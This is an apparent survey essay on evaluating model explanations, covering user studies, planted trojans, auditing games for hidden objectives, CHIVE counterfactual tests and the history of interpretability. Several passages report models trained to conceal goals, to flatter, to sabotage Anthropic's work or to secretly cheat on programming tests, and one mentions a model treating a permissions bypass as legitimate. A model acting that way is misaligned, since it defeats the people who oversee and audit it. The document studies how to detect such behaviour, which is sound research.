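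Before seeing any chart, participants predicted their chatbots' traits. On average, their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Five of these errors were optimistic. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest, factual and encouraging, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Most of the other errors concerned neutral traits, such as how funny or formal the chatbot would be. Still, people who expected more of a trait generally had chatbots that scored higher on it.

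"Misjudged" here means "disagreed with the trait score", so the finding depends on how accurate the scores are. The researchers checked the scores by having another language model write prompts that called for each trait at one of five levels. The level accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the most accurate trait score but only 34 per cent for hallucination, the score used to identify one of the 11 errors. Participants also answered on a coarser scale than that of the scores, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting their answers may have exaggerated the errors.

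People rated the chart's helpfulness at 6 out of 7. At the end of the study, those who saw it rated their trust in their chatbot at 5.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.13 in the other group. But they revised their prompts no more often, ended up with chatbots that had similar traits, and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour. The effect on trust is also doubtful, because the *increase* in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in trust at the end was the only significant result among ten comparisons of the questionnaire answers. If the effect is real, it is not necessarily a benefit, because nothing shows that the chatbots deserved more trust.

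### Better agreement with the display

The same team ran a larger trial with 246 people and a bigger model, Llama 3.1 8B (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*). Participants read a system prompt, predicted six of the chatbot's traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated how it had behaved. Everyone did this first without a display, then again with another prompt and either no display, a fixed chart of the trait scores, or a chart that changed after every message.

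The researchers measured each person's error as the typical distance between their ratings and the trait scores. People with either display had lower error than people without one, both when they predicted the traits (d = −0.49) and when they rated them afterwards (d = −0.36). The effect size d is much like Hedges' g. If the errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means that about 64 per cent of people with a display had lower error than the average person without one. The changing chart also did better than the fixed one on the main measure (d = −0.32).

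However, the display showed the numbers that served as the correct answers. People with a display could see it beside the form while they made their predictions, so Karny and colleagues treat the prediction result mainly as a check that people understood the chart. They argue that the later ratings were a real test because people had to judge the whole conversation instead of copying one chart. That takes more effort, but someone who watched the chart and roughly averaged it would get a low error without learning anything about the chatbot's replies. Simulation tests have the same problem when an explanation reveals the output.

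One participant, P224, asked the chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. P224 looked at the chart but decided to judge the text instead, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so P224 counts as one of the study's least accurate participants. Yet the researchers describe the replies as supportive on the surface. The activations may have reflected a coldness that wasn't visible in the text, or the score may have been wrong and P224 right. Ratings from independent readers who hadn't seen the scores would have helped to settle this.

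The trial offers some evidence of a benefit that doesn't depend on the scores. People without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points out of 7, while people with a display didn't. The increase was only just significant.

### How the trait scores were checked

Karny and colleagues checked the scores more thoroughly in this trial. For each trait, a language model wrote 100 system prompts, ten for each level from 1 to 10. The researchers then calculated the trait score

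s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where v is the direction for the trait and a is the activation just before the chatbot replies. A score of 1 means that a reaches as far in the direction of v as v itself does. They fitted a straight line between the requested levels and the scores, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people also read 60 of the prompts and guessed the levels, and were off by about one level on average.

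This is good evidence that the scores track what a prompt asks for, but weaker evidence that they measure what makes the chatbot behave as it does. The check compared the scores with instructions, not with replies. If a direction only detected words such as "warm" and "caring" in the prompt, its score would still rise with the requested level, even if the direction had no effect on the reply. In a second check, simulated user messages designed to bring out a trait moved its score as expected, but this also doesn't show that the direction affects the chatbot's behavior.

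A causal test would be to add or remove the empathy direction in the model's activations during a conversation and see whether the replies became warmer or colder, with random directions as a control. Karny and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar directions did influence behaviour, so theirs may well pass this test. But a good correlation doesn't guarantee a causal effect, as shown by the sparse autoencoder feature that closely tracked "Turkish" and barely affected the answer. The team warns that a display showing low toxicity while the model behaves toxically would mislead users, and this trial's measure would count those users as accurate.

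### Students and circuit diagrams

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tried to make circuits readable to non-specialists. Their website, ELIA, analyses OLMo 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. It shows heatmaps of the input words, a map of the kind of task the model appears to be doing, and a graph of features that lead from the input to the output. A second model describes each visualisation in plain language.

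Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour with ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95 per cent of the questions right, and the most experienced students got them all right. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that ELIA's written descriptions helped beginners catch up. But no group used ELIA without the descriptions, and the questions may have been easy. In interviews, students found the main circuit graph overwhelming and preferred a tool for exploring small parts of it. They also often relied on the person running the session for context.

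The study also tested ELIA's explanations without human participants. Switching off the features and paths that ELIA had identified changed the model's output much more than switching off random ones. An automatic checker compared 667 claims in the written descriptions with the data behind the pictures and confirmed 94 per cent of them.

These tests cover different parts of the explanation. Switching features off tests the graph, but students mostly rely on the sentences to understand it. The checker tests the sentences against ELIA's data, but not against what OLMo computes. For vaguer claims, it uses the model that wrote the sentences to judge whether they are plausible. It approved one statement about OLMo's early layers partly because it matched a "well-established general principle" about such layers, which makes the statement believable but isn't evidence about OLMo itself. The questions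 given to students tested whether they had understood the pages. An error in both the labels and the sentences could therefore pass every test, and students who understood the pages would learn the error.

### Specialists who can intervene

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for investigating CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tool lists the internal features that contributed most to an output, with a label and example pictures for each. Users can test this explanation themselves with a slider that changes a feature's activation from a to a(1 + m), so m = −1 switches the feature off and m = 1 doubles its activation.

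The specialists investigated two faults. In one, writing on an object made CLIP misidentify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture made CLIP choose a lower-status job. For each fault they first saw only the list of features and later got the slider.

With the list alone, participants looked for features that seemed related to the mistake. Once they had the slider, all eight tested at least one idea by changing a feature and watching the output, and six said they now based their trust on how the model responded. Seven switched off features they suspected. Two strengthened features for the right answer. One of these two also weakened the features for text, and together the changes cut "zebra" from 72 to 11 per cent and raised "banana" to 80 per cent.

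All eight participants corrected both faults, but correcting a fault does not necessarily explain it. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising what was wrong or which feature was responsible. Strengthening the "banana" feature until the model answers "banana" also gives little evidence of why it had answered "zebra". Switching off the feature for text is better evidence because it tests whether the mistake depended on that feature, although the change may also affect other features, as three participants pointed out. Only one of the eight correctly understood what the slider did to the activation.

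Participants always used the slider second, so practice may explain some of the change in how they reasoned, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. With eight participants and no comparison group, the study can show how specialists use such a tool but can't measure how much it helps them. The faults were also easy to guess from the pictures, which showed both the misleading text and the change of gender. One participant wanted to try the tool on a problem that they "genuinely could not figure out on their own".

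## Tests in which an investigator must find a known answer

A stricter experiment than Labarta and colleagues' makes the answer hard to guess and adds a group that works without the explanation. The experimenter first builds a fact into a model or establishes one by measuring what the model does. Both groups then try to find or predict that fact, and the difference between their success rates is the uplift.

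This design measures whether an explanation helps someone, but the right answer is a fact about the model, so an explanation that is merely convincing should not raise the score. With the snow classifier, one group would see heatmaps and another only the outputs, and both would say what they think the classifier relies on. If 60 per cent of people with heatmaps named the snow and 40 per cent of those without did, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. To catch a fake explanation method that always highlights the background, the experimenter needs several models with different right answers, including some with no fault.

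### Planted cues and hidden triggers

The husky experiment suggested that explanations expose misleading cues, but other studies found that practitioners struggled to find such cues. To investigate this conflict, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in classifiers of dog breeds and of hand and knee X-rays. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and counted how often the output switched to the cue's class. They classed a network as faulty if its output switched more than 85 per cent of the time and as normal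 if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

Two hundred people then rated how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, a ranking of influential training photographs, TCAV results, or only the classifier's outputs. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chose in advance, such as stripes. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the faulty classifiers. Among warned participants, only TCAV helped, and only when the cues were visible.

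Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations directly with the planted facts. Heatmaps highlighted a visible tag or stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective with blur. The heatmaps therefore contained some correct information that the participants failed to use. One reason may be that heatmaps of a normal network could also highlight a tag that the network ignored. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do so.

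A heatmap can only explain an image that someone already has. If a classifier fails whenever a fork is in view and no test photograph contains a fork, heatmaps of the test photographs won't reveal the problem. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such faults, known as trojans, in a network trained on ImageNet. Pasting a smiley emoji onto a photograph made the network output "bullfrog" 96 per cent of the time. Giving a ladle the texture of wood grain made it output "capuchin", a kind of monkey, and a real fork in the scene sometimes made it output "cicada".

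The team first ran 16 heatmap methods on images that already contained a trigger, which gave the methods an advantage. Most still struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector. The team then tested seven methods that generate new images designed to produce a chosen output, such as "cicada", and measured whether people could identify the trigger from those images. These methods achieved more than the heatmaps without needing an example of the trigger, but they left much room for improvement.

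### The auditing game

For a contest described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate. The objective was reward-model sycophancy. The model had learned to give answers that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, would score highly, even by exploiting their flaws.

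*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. This is good evidence that well-equipped investigators can find a concealed objective, but weak evidence for any particular tool, because the successful teams could combine sparse autoencoders with other techniques and might have succeeded with the training data alone.

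People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Experts are also scarce and vary in skill. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game in 2025. One agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both important. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new game.

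Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of games to compare tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The agent could chat with the model in every investigation, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

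The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by writing many varied openings for the model to continue, without looking inside the model. Tools that used activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They lowered success by three or four percentage points on models with the more effective training.

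A tool can look much better than it is when it is compared only with a weak alternative. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The agent succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder and 15 times with the best prompting tools. A researcher who tested only chat and the autoencoder might have wrongly concluded that finding the behaviour required access to activations.

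*Pando* (2026) uses a similar design to test prediction. Each of its language models learns to make yes-or-no decisions by following a decision tree over ten named fields. Every agent sees the model's decisions on the same ten random cases, and some also see an interpretability tool's output for those cases. The agents predict the model's decisions on new cases. Since the researchers know the tree, they can also check whether a tool highlights the fields that affect the model's decisions.

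### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

In these tests, the researchers put the fact into the model themselves. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* by Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which instead uses behaviour that nobody planted. CHIVE has four steps.

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
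2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
3. An Opus agent tests possible causes by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers after each edit. A separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

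In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave 9 as the highest number, and 26 of 30 answers misstated the range. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

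Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's explanations probably leave out causes or get them partly wrong. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Edits with effects in between are left out, which is sensible because a rate near 50 per cent, measured from 30 answers, has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth testing.

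A predictor agent then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. Some predictors can also call one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at a given word, with a label for each.

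The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
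| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B. For Opus, allowing more tool calls or showing more of each tool's output made almost no difference. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

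The predictors could read activations but not change them. Changing the prompt would have run the experiment they were supposed to predict, and changing activations would have come close to doing so. The result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching. The highest possible score is also unclear, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

### Why the tools did not help

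The predictors used the tools, which changed between 8 and 16 per cent of their yes-or-no answers. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether telling Gemma that the chatbot must answer in natural language would change this recommendation. None of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor predicted that the reminder would have little effect and correctly lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25.

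In another case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, it had leaned towards the right answer, based on where the name appeared in the prompt.

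The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but both were already visible in the conversation, and the descriptions rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn by reading the conversation. The descriptions mostly made Opus more likely to say that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

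These tools may fail to reveal a connection that is in the activations, or the connection may not be there, in which case researchers would need to study the model's weights or circuits. CHIVE can't distinguish these possibilities, but it suggests that knowing which concepts are active is often not enough to predict what an edit will do, as with the "Turkish" feature.

### Simpler behaviours and claims about beliefs

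Researchers at Anthropic use similar tools in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Karvonen and colleagues argue in their blog post on *Would this change your answer?* that CHIVE may understate how useful the tools are for system cards. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, while system cards examine more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly.

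System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, for example that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". CHIVE doesn't test such claims, but the blog post points out that they often imply a prediction. For example, a model's belief that it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it known otherwise. The authors conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

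In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the post, one of the researchers calls CHIVE a fair test, but not a test of the best case for interpretability, which is answering questions that are hard to answer from behaviour. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects a test, and it is very hard to stage a realistic opportunity to kill a person to find out. This is a reasonable defence of the tools, but it means they are most valuable for the questions where their answers are hardest to check.

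Another defence is that tools needn't identify the right cause if they suggest causes nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included hints, but the published causes were evidently not hard to guess.

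The team also trained models to judge claims about their own behaviour. The models improved greatly and did nearly as well as Opus did when it read the same conversations. To test whether a model has access to its own workings that outsiders lack, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about each of the two. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so their success gives no sign of such access. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training data from a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

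### Whether planted facts resemble natural ones

CHIVE's result conflicts with earlier tests in which the same kinds of tools did help. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found that information from activations helped an auditor discover secrets that models had learned to keep. One model gave clues to a secret word without saying it. But the researchers concede that training had biased this model's activations towards the secret, which made the tools "unrealistically effective".

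Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the conflict. If a model is hiding the word "gold", that concept may be active even when nobody has mentioned it. An investigator can list the active concepts and look for those that don't appear in the conversation. This doesn't work for `randomNum`, because "max" and "min" are in the prompt, and the question is whether they caused the mistake.

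Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that a planted fact can be obvious. They measured how training on a narrow topic changed a model's activations on the first few words of unrelated web text, then averaged the changes. Adding this average back into the trained model's activations made it produce text like its training data. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". An agent with access to such results identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than one that could only chat with the model.

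Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed these traces, but this doesn't reliably make a planted behaviour harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same behaviours in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour harder for an activation oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about as hard in the other four.

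Other changes to the training had larger effects. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly, but 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned it from another trained model's answers. The ranking of training methods also varied with the behaviour and the tool. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours, so the figures may not apply to larger systems. But a tool's score on one kind of planted fact is a poor guide to its score on another kind, let alone to its score on behaviour that nobody planted.

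Planting may not explain the whole conflict, because the tasks also differ. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas in CHIVE the investigator already knows the behaviour and has to judge a possible cause. A tool that helps with the search might not help with the judgement. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant behaviours in models and then have investigators judge possible causes of them, as in CHIVE. If the tools helped, planting would be the likely reason for their earlier success, and if they didn't, the difference between the tasks would be a better explanation.

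### When the investigator is an AI agent

Adebayo's study used human participants, while CHIVE used language models as predictors. Researchers can run an agent on the same test from the same starting point, with and without a tool, as many times as their budget allows. This lets them measure differences too small to detect with four human teams. But the results show only what the agent can do with the tool, and people may do better or worse.

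Agents sometimes fail to use good tools or evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool for making the model continue raw text, but the agent didn't use it in two-thirds of its attempts. In another game, the model secretly cheated on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A human programmer might well have followed up the clue. Anthropic warns that its agents lose track during long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, and that this limits what the results show about which tools would help human auditors.

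Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, compared an agent's conclusions with a person's. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations for each model, then scored them and wrote a summary report, but this exposed only one of the saboteurs. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, read some of the highest-scoring conversations and identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had found the evidence against the other two saboteurs but left it out when it summarised thousands of conversations. The test shows that an agent can miss a saboteur even after finding the evidence. It doesn't show how often people would do better, because it used only one human auditor and the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide.

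Agents can also benefit from explanations that do little for people. GPT-4's explanations, for example, helped Hong and Roth's language-model judges far more than their human volunteers. The benefit also varies between language models, as it did for Gemini and GPT-5.5 with the natural-language autoencoder. An uplift score therefore applies only to the tool and investigator tested, and a researcher can't assume that a person would get the same uplift.

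An agent can give a correct answer without anyone understanding the model. In AuditBench the agent has to describe the hidden behaviour, so a person can at least read and check its conclusion, but a CHIVE predictor only has to give a probability. This may not matter much if AI agents will carry out the audits, because they are then the tool's real users. But if people are supposed to understand the model, they need to take the test themselves. CHIVE's claims would suit such an experiment, since people could judge the same conversations with and without the same tool outputs. It would be slow, though, because the outputs for a single claim can run to thousands of words.

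## Why the two fields came to accept different evidence

No study has measured why HCI and interpretability researchers accept different evidence, so any account relies on position papers, histories and a few surveys. These sources support two causes fairly well: the fields began with different goals, and interpretability researchers grew wary of convincing pictures after many such pictures failed basic checks. Publication norms probably also contributed. The evidence that cost played a part is mostly anecdotal, and the idea that researchers avoid user studies to escape ethics approval is conjecture.

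### A tradition of testing with users

HCI researchers were testing interfaces on users long before neural networks needed explaining, and an explanation on a screen is part of an interface. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the reasoning behind user studies of explanations, although they reject these studies as tests of faithfulness. When a model advises a person, the explanation should help that person judge whether the advice is likely to be right, so the final measure is how well the person does the task. They cite Abdul and colleagues (2018) for this standard.

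In 2019, Miller argued that much work on explaining AI neglected decades of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller's argument, as summarised in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), is that explanations require attention to the user and the social context. Anyone who accepts this can hardly evaluate an explanation without a user. In research on algorithmic recourse, which overlaps with HCI and has a more practical aim, a good explanation shows a rejected loan applicant what to change, such as their income, to get a different answer next time.

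Each field's test follows from its goal. If an explanation is meant to improve someone's decisions, that is reason enough to measure those decisions.

### Pictures that looked right

Interpretability researchers had reasons to distrust their own impressions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) presents a "post-mortem" on two popular kinds of explanation, heatmaps and pictures of what single neurons respond to.

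Heatmaps were appealing because they often highlighted something sensible, such as a cat's ears. But many barely changed when researchers scrambled the network, and some looked much like the output of an edge filter. According to Leavitt and Morcos, this was easy to miss because gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges, which also catch people's attention. The heatmaps therefore look reasonable, and give researchers "the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not they reflect the model.

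Researchers often generate the image that should activate a neuron most strongly and treat it as a summary of what the neuron responds to, but this image can also mislead. In an example that Leavitt and Morcos take from Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random static, but the generated image may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

These failures are good evidence that interpretability researchers had reason to fear convincing but false explanations. They don't explain why the field runs so few experiments with people, because Leavitt and Morcos wanted more of them and listed the lack of controlled human experiments among five obstacles to progress. In two such experiments that they cite, heatmaps did not help people predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about pictures (Chandrasekaran et al., 2017) and helped only slightly with another model (Alqaraawi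 et al., 2020). Leavitt and Morcos suggest that people may have gained so little because the heatmaps had little to do with the models. If so, controlled experiments with people could have helped to expose the bad heatmaps, which researchers had mistakenly felt they understood after looking at a few examples.

### How the mechanistic community formed

Researchers who study circuits usually call their field mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its history. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish work on circuits from heatmaps, which were attracting growing scepticism. In 2021 some of the same researchers, by then at Anthropic, defined the goal as reverse-engineering a network's computations, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into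 readable source code.

That goal suggests its own test, since recovered source code is correct if it does what the original program does, whether or not a particular reader finds it helpful. Researchers can carry out this test because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, they can intervene on a neural network in ways they can't with a human brain.

Many members of the new community came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether. They had often joined because of arguments that language models threatened humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. People with these concerns would presumably worry most about an explanation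 that makes a dangerous model look safe.

Saphra and Wiegreffe document a split between the community and academic researchers who already studied language models using similar methods. These researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. A popular guide, for example, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. HCI hardly appears in this history, so the community's isolation may not explain why it ran so few user studies.

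The preference for tests without human participants predates the mechanistic community and extends beyond it. Deletion tests on heatmaps date from 2015, and peer-reviewed papers at the main machine-learning conferences claim to test faithfulness far more often than to run user studies. The mechanistic community probably inherited this preference and gave it a stronger justification.

### Why approval can't show faithfulness

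Jacovi and Goldberg gave the most explicit argument for keeping human judgement out of faithfulness tests. Their argument is as follows, with one implicit step filled in.

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.
2. People don't know how the model reached its output. If they did, they wouldn't need the explanation.
3. People who judge an explanation can therefore compare it only with their own ideas about how the model works, or how it should work.
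4. An explanation that matches those ideas is plausible.
5. People's approval is therefore evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

The same reasoning rules out comparing explanations with answers that people prepared in advance. Suppose annotators mark the words that should decide whether a film review is positive. If the model relies on other words, a faithful explanation will disagree with the annotators and get a low score. Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers also need to explain wrong outputs, and what the model *should* have done is a poor guide to why it produced them.

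The second premise has exceptions, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' deliberately flawed snow classifier. But in such cases evaluators can check the explanation against the known answer, so they don't need anyone's opinion of it. Expertise in machine learning doesn't replace that knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too much.

The argument holds against ratings but not against measured prediction. In a forward simulation test, participants predict the model's outputs instead of rating the explanation. Suppose one group hears that the snow classifier uses the animal's muzzle, and another hears that it uses the snow. The first explanation is more plausible, but people who believe it will wrongly predict "husky" for a husky on snow, so they will score low however much they like it.

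Jacovi and Goldberg themselves allow for this kind of test. They discuss forward simulation as a way to measure fidelity, which is how often an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. If the explanation is a decision tree, researchers can count the matches directly because the tree produces its own outputs, but a heatmap produces none, so people have to turn it into predictions.

They do object to measuring how well people perform the task that the model is meant to help with, because an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful, as the punctuation heatmap does for their imaginary classifier. The heatmap could also inflate scores on a prediction test if people saw it while making their predictions, because highlighted punctuation would reveal that the model would be wrong. Hase and Bansal's forward test prevents this by withholding explanations while people make their predictions.

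### Whether the model contains an explanation

The first premise is that the model contains something for an explanation to match. *Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026), presented at the HCI conference CHI, challenges this premise. It attributes three beliefs to mainstream explainable AI: that the thing to be explained already exists inside the model, that researchers can discover at least some of it, and that their tools and perspective have a negligible effect on what they find.

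Morreale and colleagues draw on the philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that observers are never fully separate from what they observe. Barad developed the idea from quantum physics, where light can behave like a wave or like particles depending on how the experimenter measures it. Morreale and colleagues argue that an explanation likewise arises from the model, the person, the tool and the setting together. Changing any of these can produce a different explanation, and none is the single correct one.

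The paper illustrates this with an imaginary interface for a program that turns text into music. A developer wants to know what the program has learned about "sacred" music and requests a string quartet for a sacred ceremony. The developer then replaces "sacred" with "religious", or mutes training recordings from one region, and several users describe how the music changes. Comparing their descriptions might show that the program links sacredness to organs and choirs only when its training data include music from that region. The paper proposes this design but reports no experiment with it.

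Morreale and colleagues also criticise a real circuit in which researchers grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan". Some of these features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Jordan. The example supports part of their case, because people chose the grouping and the label. Researchers also make choices in activation patching, where the altered sentence they pick determines what the test can find. Morreale and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that one method can produce incompatible explanations of the same network.

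But the "Michael Jordan" example also counts against their broader conclusion. The label is misleading because of what activates the features, which doesn't depend on who is looking. Similarly, greying out the snow lowers the score for "wolf" by the same amount whoever runs the test. An explanation's claims about the model are true or false regardless of the reader, even though its wording and usefulness can depend on the reader.

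Morreale and colleagues suggest that explanations gain credibility when different methods repeatedly agree. But agreement helps only if the methods don't share a fault. For example, several heatmap methods could agree on a photograph because they all emphasise edges.

Morreale and colleagues' philosophy can't explain why HCI adopted user studies, since their paper appeared long afterwards. They also say that a substantial part of HCI research assumes an objective reality that scientific tools can measure. The experiments with food photographs and fraud analysts fit that description.

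Saphra and Wiegreffe also offer a political explanation. They say that a few institutions dominate mechanistic interpretability and set its agenda, and they point to those institutions' funding. They report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given the field millions of dollars in grants. This helps explain why the field grew, but it doesn't show that funders influenced which tests researchers used.

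### Goals and audiences overlap

Different audiences need different explanations. Orgad and colleagues list several examples: developers may want to know which training data to remove, clinicians need explanations in clinical terms, users need to know when to overrule the model, and auditors need a summary of the whole system. A test that suits one group may be irrelevant to another.

But researchers' goals don't reliably determine their tests. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted their explanations to increase trust, 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 18 wanted to debug a model and three mentioned compliance with regulations. Trust is an attitude people have, yet only four of the 34 had run a user study to evaluate their explanations. That survey question was about correctness, so some may have measured trust separately.

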